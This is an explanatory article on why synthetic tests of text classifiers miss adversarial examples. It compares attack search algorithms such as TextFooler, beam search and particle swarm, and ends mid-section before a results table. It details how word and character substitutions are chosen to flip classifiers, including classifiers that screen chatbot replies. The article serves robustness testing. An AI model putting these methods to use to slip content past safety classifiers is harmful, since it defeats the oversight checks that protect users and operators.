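# Why Tests of Text Classifiers Miss Adversarial Examples

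## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and how synthetic tests are made

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. One classifier might label film reviews as "positive" or "negative", while another might sort news stories into world affairs, sports, business and technology. Most classifiers that researchers test are machine-learning models trained on thousands of correctly labeled texts. Given a new text, the trained model computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score.

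MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you* lists spam filters, hate-speech flagging and the detection of sensitive political speech among the uses of text classification. More recently, companies have begun to use classifiers to check chatbots' replies. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes a bank whose chatbot answers routine questions about account balances and credit cards. A reply that a customer could take for financial advice could expose the bank to liability, so a text classifier labels each reply as financial advice or not before the customer sees it. Such a classifier can also check for leaks of sensitive information, as *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) notes.

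The obvious way to check the classifier is to run it on labelled texts that it did not see in training and count the right answers, but this covers only the wordings in the test set. A chatbot can phrase the same advice in many ways, and a classifier that catches "you should move your savings into bonds" may miss "you ought to shift your savings into bonds". Synthetic tests look for such errors. A tester takes a text that the classifier labels correctly, makes a small change that should not affect the label, and checks whether the label changes.

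### Adversarial examples

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that produced a well-known adversarial example from a film review. The original sentence was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The review was still negative, but the classifier, which had labelled the original correctly, mislabelled the new version.

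The changed sentence is an adversarial example, which is a text altered so that the classifier mislabels it even though its correct label has not changed. Sometimes changing one word is enough to cause the error. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) show a classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", it rated the sentence as negative, with confidence that rounds to 100%.

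The second half of the definition is the harder one to apply to text. Researchers took the idea of adversarial examples from image recognition, where a change to a picture can be too small for a person to see. Text has no equivalent. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that any two different sentences are visibly different, so researchers have to decide what a change must preserve. They usually choose meaning, because a change that preserves the meaning should also preserve the correct label.

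Replacing a word without changing a text's meaning usually leaves the correct label unchanged. Morris and colleagues give an exception in a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Jin and colleagues give a case from a related task, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence about a kid in a red hat running implies that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running, though "girl" looks like a harmless substitute for "kid".

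### The four parts of an attack

Researchers call an automated search for adversarial examples an attack, even when the classifier's own developer runs it. TextAttack, the software library by Morris and colleagues, reproduces 16 published attacks by combining four kinds of interchangeable parts. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts attacks by the same four kinds of parts.

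Whether an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's goal. Usually any wrong label counts, but an attacker may want a specific one, such as "not financial advice".

The transformation is the kind of edit that produces new versions of the text, such as swapping a word for a synonym, misspelling a word, replacing a letter with a lookalike from another alphabet, or deleting a word.

Constraints are automatic filters that throw out unsuitable versions. Some act before any edit, for instance by protecting very common words such as "the". Others compare the new text with the old one and reject it if a grammar checker finds new errors or if a similarity score falls below some threshold. A version that an attack may actually try on the classifier is a candidate, and all the candidates for one original text make up its candidate set. (Papers often call this the search space.)

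Finally, the search algorithm decides which candidates to try and in what order. Each run of the classifier on one candidate is a query.

Four of the attacks in TextAttack show how the parts combine. The goal in each is any wrong label.

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swap a word for a synonym | Word similarity, same part of speech, sentence similarity | Go through the words in order of importance |
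| BAE | Swap a word for one that a language model predicts in its place | Same part of speech, sentence similarity | Go through the words in order of importance |
| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap or replace letters | Limit on the number of letter edits | Go through the words in order of importance |
| Alzantot's genetic attack | Swap a word for a synonym | Limit on the share of words changed, word similarity, fluency | Keep a population of changed texts, then mix and mutate the best |

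The transformation and the constraints together determine the candidate set. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) observe that a larger candidate set means a looser definition of a valid adversarial example. A larger set also makes it easier to find a candidate that flips the classifier's prediction, so an attack can look stronger only because its constraints are weaker.

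### One run of TextFooler

TextFooler, an algorithm by Jin and colleagues, needs only the label and scores that the classifier outputs. Given a sentence that the classifier labels correctly, it works as follows.

1. Delete each word in turn and query the classifier on what is left. The importance of a word is the drop in the score for the correct label when the word is missing. If the deletion changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the score of the new label.
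2. Sort the words by importance and drop very common ones such as "the" and "when".
3. Take the most important remaining word and fetch up to 50 synonyms. These come from a word embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers. Its makers adjusted this one so that synonyms have similar lists. Jin and colleagues accept a synonym only if its similarity to the original word, on a scale with a maximum of 1, is above 0.7.
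4. Discard synonyms that are a different part of speech. Put each survivor into the sentence and discard it if a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, scores the new sentence as too far from the old one.
5. Query the classifier on every candidate that is left. If at least one flips the label, return the flip with the highest sentence similarity and stop.
6. If none does, keep the substitute that lowers the score for the correct label the most, provided that one lowers it at all. Then go back to step 3 with the next word on the list.

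If the list runs out before the label flips, TextFooler returns nothing, and the sentence counts as one that the classifier withstood.

This procedure doesn't test every replacement on its own, as the film review shows. The published version has three changed words, so the first two replacements must have lowered the score without flipping the label, and the third flipped it. Suppose TextFooler replaced "contrived" with "engineered" first. It then tried "circumstances" only in a sentence that already contained "engineered", so we can't tell from the run whether "circumstances" alone would have flipped the label.

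Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking in step 1. When Jin and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they instead picked the words at random and changed the same share of each text, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. A good search order matters because the attack tries so few of the possible changes.

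### The size of the candidate set

Take a text of W words in which each word has T possible substitutes. Every word can stay as it is or take one of its substitutes, which makes T + 1 options per word, and the choices multiply. Yoo and colleagues therefore give the number of changed texts as

(T + 1)^W − 1

where the −1 removes the original, the one combination in which nothing changes. For a sentence of 20 words with 10 substitutes each, this comes to 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20. At a million queries a second, trying them all would take some 21 million years.

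The formula counts candidates before the constraints remove any. Even if the constraints removed half the substitutes for every word, 6^20 − 1 texts would remain, about 3.7 × 10^15.

Nearly all of those versions change many words at once. The same sentence has only 20 × 10 = 200 versions with exactly one changed word, and 19,000 with exactly two. Checking every one-word change therefore takes little compute for a single sentence and a short synonym list, but checking every combination is infeasible.

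TextFooler tests very few of the 6.7 × 10^20 candidates. With 10 substitutes per word, it makes at most 221 queries: one for the original sentence, 20 for the deletions and 200 for the substitutes. In practice, with a longer synonym list and with filters, Jin and colleagues needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. More thorough search algorithms need much more computation. Morris and colleagues cut their sample of long reviews from 1,000 to 100 because some attacks would have taken over four days on the full set.

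### What testers measure

Two numbers dominate the literature. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds at least one flip that it counts as valid. Adversarial accuracy, which Jin and colleagues call after-attack accuracy, is the share of all texts still labelled correctly once the attack has done its best. Each follows from the other if one knows the ordinary accuracy:

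adversarial accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For the BERT film-review classifier, 86.0% and 11.5% imply an attack success rate of about 86.6%.

Adversarial accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier. The figure of 11.5% for film reviews means only that 11.5% of them survived TextFooler, not that they would be safe from other attacks. Morris and colleagues ran five attacks on one classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 77.30%. Its adversarial accuracy was 64.57% under HotFlip, 59.01% under an attack by Pruthi and colleagues that imitates typing errors, 25.51% under BAE, 23.46% under DeepWordBug and 2.23% under TextFooler. A developer who had run only HotFlip would have been fairly satisfied with the classifier. Some of TextFooler's lead may come from flips that should not count, but the differences between attacks on the same classifier are very large.

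Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. In a black-box attack, the tester can only submit texts and see the model's outputs. TextFooler works this way, but it needs the scores as well as the label because it ranks words by changes in the score. In a white-box attack, the tester can inspect the model itself, including its gradients. A gradient measures how much the model's score would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. The tester can use it to estimate the effect of thousands of replacements at one position without running the classifier on each, and then run it only on the promising ones. HotFlip chooses its word swaps this way.

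The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks that change a model's input as "evasion" and treats white-box and black-box evasion separately. Developers have an advantage in testing. A bank that owns its classifier, for example, can use the gradients, while an outsider typically has to rely on queries.

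### What "miss" can mean

In August 2025 Kalyan Veeramachaneni, a research scientist at MIT and the senior author of the study by Xu and colleagues, said that existing methods have a hard time finding such weaknesses and miss many examples that they should catch. Chandler, who reports the remark, doesn't say how many. The claim seems at odds with the success rates of over 80% that Xu and colleagues cite for recent attacks, so it is unclear how much these methods miss.

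Tests of text classifiers may miss a great deal, because the success rate counts sentences, whereas Veeramachaneni was talking about examples. "Miss" can refer to four different errors, and no single experiment measures all of them.

An attack may report a vulnerable sentence as safe because its search never reaches a candidate in the set that would change the classifier's prediction. TextFooler can make this error if an early replacement leads it away from a combination that would have worked, because it never undoes a change. The error lowers the attack's success rate and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Researchers can detect it by running several search algorithms on the same candidates, or by trying every candidate when the set is small enough.

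An attack may also find one flip and leave the sentence's other flips unrecorded. TextFooler stops at the first word that yields a flip, and if several synonyms for that word work, it keeps only one. This doesn't affect the success rate, which is the same whether a sentence has one adversarial example or ten thousand. One flip is enough if the tester only wants to show that a sentence is vulnerable, but it is little help in working out which words cause the most trouble or in collecting examples to retrain the classifier. A full count of one-word substitutions would include the one-word flips that such an attack leaves out.

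An attack also misses weaknesses to edits it never makes. TextFooler does not misspell words, insert new ones or rephrase whole sentences, so no improvement to its search could find weaknesses to those changes. It does delete each word in turn to rank the words by importance, and some of these deletions flip the label, but it uses the results only for the ranking and never reports the shortened sentence as an adversarial example. Researchers have to vary the kind of edit to learn how much a test misses in this way.

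The last kind of miss happens in the filters. A filter can reject a good candidate because its similarity score is slightly too low or because a tagger got the part of speech wrong. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity filter, adversarial accuracy on film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, so the filter had been blocking flips on about one review in twenty. These figures don't show how many of those flips were valid. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "place" in the phrase "melrose place" to "spot" when the filter was on. Without the filter, it chose "mise", which makes no sense there.

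"Mise" illustrates the opposite error, a false alarm, in which the attack counts a flip as an adversarial example even though the edit changed the correct label or made the text meaningless. Morris and colleagues found a clearer example among TextFooler's outputs. A review praised a film's makers for delivering "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier switched from positive to negative. The attack counted this as a success, but a reader who saw only the second version would probably call it negative too.

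Separating real adversarial examples from false alarms requires judging whether the changed sentence keeps the original's meaning. Veeramachaneni describes having a large language model compare the two sentences, while others ask people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) has participants label both original and changed texts; if they do significantly worse on the changed ones, a good share of the supposed adversarial examples are invalid. Researchers disagree about how often TextFooler's outputs preserve the original meaning.

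Loosening a filter lets through more valid candidates but also more false alarms, and tightening it does the reverse. Since false alarms raise the success rate and most kinds of miss lower it, the two can offset each other. An attack with a success rate of 80% may have missed many real adversarial examples and counted false alarms in their place.

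## Search algorithms compared on the same candidates

Researchers can measure how often a search algorithm misses adversarial examples by running several algorithms on the same texts with the same substitutes and filters. If one algorithm finds substitutions that change the classifier's label for a text and another finds none, the second has missed an adversarial example.

### How the algorithms work

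TextFooler uses a ranked greedy search, which settles one word at a time in order of importance. Yoo and colleagues compare this search with four others. All five score a candidate by the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong labels, and none may change the same word twice.

In each round, full greedy search tries every substitute for every unchanged word, without using a ranking, and keeps the single best change. The next round starts from the resulting text.

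Beam search works the same way but keeps several texts after each round. The number it keeps is the beam width, b, and beam search with b = 1 is a full greedy search.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of changed texts, 60 in this comparison. In each round it picks pairs of texts, favouring those with higher scores, and combines words from both into a new text. It then replaces a random word in the new text with the best substitute.

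Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of 60 texts. For each text, it generates all possible one-word changes and samples one. It then mixes the result with the best version of that text so far and with the best text in the population. Both population methods stop after 20 rounds if they have not found a text that flips the classifier's prediction.

The number of queries grows very differently for the five methods. The table shows how it grows for a text of W words with T substitutes per word, where p is the population size and g is the number of rounds. The last column gives each method's approximate maximum for a 20-word sentence with 10 substitutes per word.

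| Search algorithm | Growth in queries | 20 words, 10 substitutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | W × T | 220 |
| Full greedy | W² × T | 2,100 |
| Beam, width 8 | b × W² × T | 15,400 |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 240,000 |

For a text ten times as long, ranked greedy search needs ten times as many queries, but full greedy search needs almost a hundred times as many.

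### A flip that greedy search misses

In a made-up example, only two words of a text have substitutes. Word A can become a1 or a2, and word B can become b1. The classifier has two labels, so it makes a mistake once the probability of the wrong label passes 0.50.

| Changes made | Probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| a1 | 0.30 |
| a2 | 0.20 |
| b1 | 0.15 |
| a1 and b1 | 0.40 |
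| a2 and b1 | 0.60 |

Suppose A is the more important word. Ranked greedy search tries a1 and a2, keeps a1 because 0.30 is higher than 0.20, and moves on to B. Adding b1 gives 0.40. No words are left, so the search reports the text as safe, although a2 with b1 would have flipped it. Full greedy search also misses this pair, because a1 is the best of the three single changes.

A beam of width 2 keeps both a1 and a2 after the first round. In the second round it tries b1 with each of them and finds the flip at 0.60.

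A ranked search would also have succeeded if it had started with the less important word. It would have kept b1, since 0.15 is higher than 0.10, and then found that a2 works better than a1 once b1 is in the sentence. The greedy searches fail because they score a2 on its own.

A wider beam makes this kind of miss rarer but doesn't rule it out. If A had a third substitute that scored 0.25 on its own, the beam of width 2 would keep it and a1 and drop a2. TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms per word, so a useful one can easily rank too low for a beam of width 8 to keep.

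### The comparison by Yoo and colleagues

Papers that proposed a new search algorithm often changed the candidates too. For example, Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with Alzantot's genetic attack, even though the two attacks filter sentences with different models. Morris and colleagues found that looser constraints explained TextFooler's lead. Yoo and colleagues therefore compared search algorithms on the same candidates.

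They built three candidate sets, each with a part-of-speech filter:

- Neighbours from the word embedding that TextFooler uses, with a word similarity of at least 0.9. A second filter, BERTScore, compares the two sentences using BERT's own word vectors and also requires 0.9.
- Substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning, with the same BERTScore filter.
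- Synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, with a filter that requires a Universal Sentence Encoder similarity of 0.9.

Yoo and colleagues attacked two classifiers, BERT and an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word), on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 short film reviews. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These five pairings of classifier and dataset, each tested with three candidate sets, make 15 combinations.

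The table shows three of the combinations for BERT. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search algorithm | Yelp, WordNet | Film reviews, HowNet | Film reviews, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | 53.9% (118) | 48.8% (49) | 17.6% (12) |
| Ranked greedy, by deletion | 54.3% (238) | 53.6% (59) | 17.0% (29) |
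| Full greedy | 63.2% (1,480) | 78.6% (214) | 20.6% (35) |
| Beam, width 8 | 67.3% (9,674) | 81.2% (632) | 21.8% (175) |
| Genetic | 62.1% (8,257) | 80.0% (1,670) | 21.8% (516) |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% (28,971) | 82.4% (2,039) | 21.8% (2,413) |

Particle swarm succeeded on 74.9% of the Yelp reviews and ranked greedy search on 54.3%. So on at least 20.6% of the reviews, particle swarm found a flip that ranked greedy search missed. That is more than a quarter of the reviews that particle swarm flipped. For the film reviews with HowNet substitutes, the share is over a third. Both algorithms had the same candidates available, so these misses come entirely from the search.

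For the film reviews, a full greedy search closes most of the gap and needs only 214 queries. Ranked search seems to do worse partly because of how it ranks words. Deleting a word shows how much the classifier relies on it, but not whether any allowed substitute would push the classifier toward an error. Yoo and colleagues also tried a ranking called PWWS, which takes into account the largest rise in score that any substitute for the word can produce. It raised the success rate of ranked search from 53.6% to 73.6%, but used 205 queries, nearly as many as full greedy search.

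In other combinations, the choice of algorithm makes little difference. For sentence pairs with embedding neighbours, ranked greedy search succeeded on 18.5%, and both particle swarm and the beam of width 8 succeeded on 20.1%. With HowNet substitutes on the same pairs, ranked greedy search succeeded on 84.8% and the beam on 89.4%, so the rates were far higher but the gap was still small. The gap also depends on the classifier, and a weak search can look adequate when the classifier is easy to fool. On film reviews with HowNet substitutes, ranked greedy search trailed particle swarm by 28.8 points against BERT but by only 8.8 against the LSTM, where it succeeded on 80.2% of the reviews.

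A more elaborate algorithm also doesn't always find more adversarial examples. The genetic algorithm used more queries than the beam search of width 8 in 11 of the 15 combinations and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm's success rate was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than the beam search's, but it used about six times as many queries, even when Yoo and colleagues leave out one extreme case. Its advantage came mostly from the long Yelp reviews. On the film reviews and sentence pairs, the two success rates never differed by more than 1.2 points.

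All of these success rates are lower bounds on how many texts are vulnerable. Particle swarm found flips for 74.9% of the Yelp reviews, so at least that many have one in the candidate set. The other 25.1% may have none, or may have flips that particle swarm didn't reach in its 20 rounds. A longer run or a different algorithm can raise the figure, but a failed search can't prove that a text is safe, which requires checking every candidate or a mathematical proof.

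The bound also covers only the candidates in the set, and it counts any false alarms as flips.

### Query budgets

Particle swarm's extra 20.6 points on Yelp took about 120 times as many queries per success. A tester with a limited number of queries needs the algorithm that finds the most adversarial examples within that limit. Yoo and colleagues measured success rates at limits of up to 20,000 queries per text on Yelp and 3,000 on the film reviews and sentence pairs.

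With very few queries, taking the words in random order or ranking them by gradient works best. Ranking by deletion uses one query per word before the search tries any substitutes. On both kinds of review, greedy search with this ranking soon takes the lead, but full greedy and beam search later overtake it. On the sentence pairs, the ranking doesn't help enough to make up for the queries it uses.

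Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and ranked greedy search for longer ones, unless the tester cares only about the success rate. Even a developer with unlimited access to the classifier may settle for a search that makes few queries when there are thousands of long texts to check, or when each query runs a large language model. The averages in the table understate how many queries the algorithms make, because they leave out the texts on which an algorithm searched to the end and failed.

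A tester who uses fewer queries may get worse flips as well as fewer of them. Beam search changed the smallest share of words, and texts with fewer changed words were generally closer to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder.

### Computational hardness and guarantees

No algorithm can probably find the best candidate for every classifier without trying them all. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that the problem is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved it quickly in every case would also quickly solve a large family of famous problems. Nobody has found a fast method for those problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

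The proof uses one of those problems, called subset sum, which is to find numbers in a list that add up exactly to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target 17. These can be turned into an imaginary four-word text, with one number for each word. Each word the tester keeps adds its number to a total, and replaced words add nothing. An imaginary classifier gives the wrong label its highest score when the total is exactly 17, so finding the best changed text is the same as solving the subset sum problem.

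Greedy search fails here as well. The total starts at 30, and the best single change is to replace the 14, which leaves 16. Any further replacement moves the total away from the target of 17, so the search is stuck. The solution is to replace the 5 and the 8, but replacing either one first leaves the total further from 17 than replacing the 14 does.

The proof is about the worst case. Unless those famous problems turn out to be easy, it rules out a fast search that is guaranteed to work on every classifier. It doesn't show that flips are hard to find in BERT, and a tester usually needs only one flip, which may be much easier to find than the best candidate.

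Lei and colleagues also worked out a condition under which greedy search does come with a guarantee. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that the tester can reach by changing only the words in the set S. The function f is submodular if it has diminishing returns: making one more word available for change helps less, or at most equally, when more words are already available. In symbols, for any set X contained in a larger set Y, and any word x outside Y,

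f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y)

If f is submodular, choosing words greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the score.

The made-up text with words A and B breaks the condition. Changing only B raises the score from 0.10 to 0.15, a gain of 0.05. If A is already available, adding B raises the best score from 0.30 to 0.60, a gain of 0.30. Returns therefore increase instead of diminishing, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

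Even when the guarantee applies, it doesn't ensure that greedy search will find a flip whenever one exists. Suppose the best candidate would raise the score from 0.10 to 0.60. Greedy search is guaranteed at least 63% of that gain, which would bring the score to only about 0.42. Because this is below 0.50, the attack could still report a vulnerable text as safe. The theorem also doesn't match practice exactly, because the definition of f lets the tester revise earlier substitutes whenever a new word becomes available, whereas TextFooler never revises them.

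Lei and colleagues proved submodularity only under narrow conditions. One proof covers a simplified convolutional network, which scores short windows of words. The windows must not overlap, the weights in the last layer can't be negative, and every substitute must raise the output of every filter. The other proof covers a recurrent network whose memory is a single number, while the LSTM in their experiments had 512 hidden units. Neither proof covers BERT, but Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models of its type may be approximately submodular. On film reviews with HowNet, full greedy search scored 78.6%, close to particle swarm's 82.4%, which fits that idea. The wider gap on Yelp, 63.2% against 74.9%, fits it less well.

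Greedy search can be repaired without keeping a whole population. Lei and colleagues used gradients to choose up to five words at a time and then tried combinations of substitutes for them, which would have caught the pair a2 and b1. With the same substitutes and a limit of 20% of the words, their method raised the success rate against a convolutional classifier from 28.4% to 45.4% on fake-news detection, from 24.9% to 45.3% on spam and from 45.0% to 55.9% on Yelp. It was also faster than ordinary greedy search. Part of the gain, however, came from random noise in the classifier's outputs. The experimenters had left on dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. As Lei and colleagues acknowledge, the effect of a single replacement was hard to distinguish from this noise, which put the one-word method at a disadvantage.

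Another repair is to let the search revise earlier replacements. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) describes a local search that can add, undo or exchange a replacement at each step, and that continues until no step improves the score. In the example, it would reach a1 and b1 at 0.40, exchange a1 for a2 and find the flip. The search has a performance guarantee even when f isn't submodular, but the guarantee weakens as f gets further from being submodular. Like the guarantee for greedy search, it bounds the score but doesn't ensure a flip.

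### Are simple heuristics enough?

Some researchers doubt that elaborate search is worth the effort. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, tried to improve search for text by estimating gradients from queries, which had worked well on images. Their method barely improved on existing ones, and some very crude methods did surprisingly well.

Berger and colleagues' simplest baseline goes through the words in random order and tries one random substitute for each, keeping it if the score doesn't fall. A stronger version, continued sampling, makes repeated passes through the text until the label flips or the budget runs out. It has an unfair advantage because it can change the same word more than once. They ran both against the BERT film-review classifier from Yoo and colleagues' comparison, using embedding neighbours as substitutes, with tight constraints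 (thresholds at 0.9), looser constraints (0.7) and no constraints. Success rates follow, again with average queries in brackets.

| Search algorithm | Thresholds at 0.9 | Thresholds at 0.7 | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.5% (5) | 33.6% (9) | 68.3% (12) |
| Random, continued sampling | 17.3% (15) | 63.9% (18) | 98.7% (16) |
| Ranked greedy, by deletion | 17.0% (30) | 78.8% (68) | 99.8% (148) |
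| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 90.2% (933) | 100.0% (2,504) |

In the tight setting, continued sampling matches ranked greedy search with half the queries. Berger and colleagues explain this by counting the available substitutes. At a word similarity of 0.9, the average word in the embedding has only 0.72 neighbours, and the other filters remove some of those. Many words have no substitute and the rest have two or three, so an algorithm has very little to search. This also explains the small differences in the embedding column of Yoo and colleagues' results.

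Without constraints, the opposite happens, because so many candidates flip the label that random sampling soon finds one. But the resulting text is worse, since continued sampling changed 37.5% of the words on average, compared with 8.9% for beam search.

Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. Their results support this for the two extreme settings, but not the broader claim in the subtitle, "Simple Heuristics Suffice". With thresholds at 0.7, which is also TextFooler's threshold for word similarity, one random pass finds 33.6% and beam search 90.2%. Continued sampling has more freedom but still trails beam search by 26 points. Yoo and colleagues also found a large gap with HowNet, where greedy search with a random word order reached 48.8% and particle swarm 82.4%.

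Ranked greedy search works better as a simple method. In the 0.7 setting, it came within 12 points of beam search on film reviews and within 2 points on sentence pairs, with far fewer queries. It also beat Berger and colleagues' gradient-estimating search, which reached 60.5% on film reviews with almost the same number of queries. But if the test is meant to find which texts are vulnerable, a 12-point gap still means it misses many of them.

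A search result is only a lower bound, even when several algorithms agree on it. In the tight setting, three different algorithms all stopped at 21.8% in Yoo and colleagues' experiment, but particle swarm reached 22.0% when Berger and colleagues ran it again on the same classifier with the same constraints.

### BeamAttack and GAversary

Recent attacks have much higher reported success rates than their rivals, but they usually differ in the edits they make as well as in how they search. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extended an earlier beam-search attack and tested it on BODEGA, a benchmark with five misinformation tasks such as detecting propaganda and checking facts. One target classifier, built on RoBERTa (a successor to BERT), already had adversarial examples in its training data.

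On propaganda detection, BeamAttack changed this classifier's prediction on 97% of the texts, using about 10,300 queries per text. BERT-ATTACK, which combines a greedy search with substitutes from a language model, changed it on 32% with 118 queries per text, and DeepWordBug changed it on 17% with 27.

Beam search is better than greedy search, so it probably explains some of this lead. But BeamAttack can also delete words, and it accepts a language model's substitutes without checking whether they mean the same as the original words. Fazla and colleagues varied the beam width on 30 of the propaganda texts. A width of 10 succeeded on 93% of them, and every larger width they tried succeeded on 100%. However, they increased the number of substitutes per word along with the width and never tried a width of 1, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the success came from the search and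 how much from the edits.

Human judges rated a sample of texts from the fact-checking task, nearly all from attacks on the RoBERTa classifier. They found that only 7% of BeamAttack's texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. In one case, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" had become "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". BeamAttack's success rate on this classifier and task was 100%, but if the sample is at all typical, most of those successes were not valid adversarial examples. Fazla and colleagues blame the language model's suggestions for the changed meanings and suspect that the deletions caused much of the nonsense.

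GAversary, a genetic attack, raises the same problem. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) compared it with BAE and A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradient. Against BERT on film reviews, GAversary reduced accuracy from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE reduced it to 36.5% and A2T to 59.8%. Against a convolutional classifier, GAversary reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE.

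GAversary also changed many more words. In the attack on the convolutional classifier, it changed 21.4% of them, compared with 12.9% for BAE and 13.7% for A2T. Against the same type of classifier on news stories, GAversary changed 13.1% of the words and BAE changed 6.7%. GAversary has no filter for part of speech or sentence similarity, and it replaced "the" with "per" in several of its outputs.

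GAversary makes extra changes partly because it starts with up to five replacements in every text of its first population. Starting that far from the original, it will often miss a single replacement that would have changed the classifier's label. Its score also has no penalty for changing more words. Five words are a quarter of an average film review in this dataset and about 12% of an average news story, close to the shares of changed words that Singh and colleagues measured.

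Singh and colleagues did not show that the genetic search itself is better. To do so, they would have had to run it with BAE's substitutes and filters, or run BAE's search with GAversary's substitutes. The earlier genetic algorithm rarely beat plain beam search when Yoo and colleagues gave both the same candidates, so the extra edits are more likely than the search to explain most of GAversary's lead.

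## Exhaustive checks, proofs and statistical bounds

Running the classifier on every candidate is the direct way to find vulnerable texts that all the search algorithms missed, since comparing the algorithms can't reveal them. If no candidate changes the label, the text is safe within that set of candidates.

A classifier's oracle accuracy is the share of texts that it labels correctly under every candidate. Subtracting oracle accuracy from adversarial accuracy gives the share of texts for which the attack missed an adversarial example.

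### A sentence with 2,951 candidates

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, ran exhaustive checks on small classifiers. One of their examples is the film-review sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." A typo in their experiment replaces a letter with a neighbouring key on the keyboard. Each letter has only one permitted replacement, and a sentence can contain up to three typos. The example has 26 letters, so the number of changed versions with one, two or three typos is

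26 + (26 × 25)/2 + (26 × 25 × 24)/6 = 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951

A small classifier can easily process 2,951 versions. But with three typos, the count grows roughly with the cube of the sentence's length. The longest film-review sentence in the test set has 1,436,026 versions, including the original. The longest news story has 260,282 versions with up to two typos. A third typo would bring that to about 62 million, and Huang and colleagues stopped at two for news stories because of the computation required.

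Synonyms produce much smaller sets, since many words have few synonyms or none. With up to three replaced words, no film-review sentence had more than 5,136 versions. Sets of one-word changes are smaller still, small enough to count in full, but the hardness result of Lei and colleagues makes it unlikely that any shortcut will always work for larger sets.

### How HotFlip chooses its changes

Huang and colleagues compared the exhaustive check with HotFlip, the gradient-based attack. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (*HotFlip*, 2017) designed it mainly for classifiers that read text character by character. In one of their examples, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about the South African township of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95% confidence).

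HotFlip treats each position in the text as a row of switches, one for every character in the alphabet, with only the current character's switch turned on. For each switch, it takes the gradient of the classifier's loss, a number for how wrong the output is. For replacing character a with character b, HotFlip computes

estimated rise in loss = gradient for b − gradient for a

HotFlip estimates the effect of every character replacement at every position from one run of the classifier and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. To make several changes, it uses a beam search, recomputing the gradients after each change. With a beam width of 10 and three changes, this takes about 30 runs and 30 backward passes. In a text of 100 characters with an alphabet of 70, the same search would take about 210,000 runs if it tested each replacement directly.

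The saving reduces accuracy, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while replacing a letter is a sudden, larger change. Suppose part of a network adds max(0, x − 2) to the score for the wrong label, and the current letter gives x = 1. The output stays at 0 for small changes in x, so the gradient is also 0. A replacement that gives x = 5 would add 3 to the wrong label's score, but HotFlip would estimate no effect.

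### What the exhaustive checks found

Huang and colleagues trained some classifiers normally and others with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. They used HotFlip both to produce these examples and to test the resulting classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for film-review sentences with up to three changes and for news stories with up to two. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of vulnerable texts that HotFlip failed to flip. A text is vulnerable if the classifier labels the original correctly but mislabels at least one candidate.

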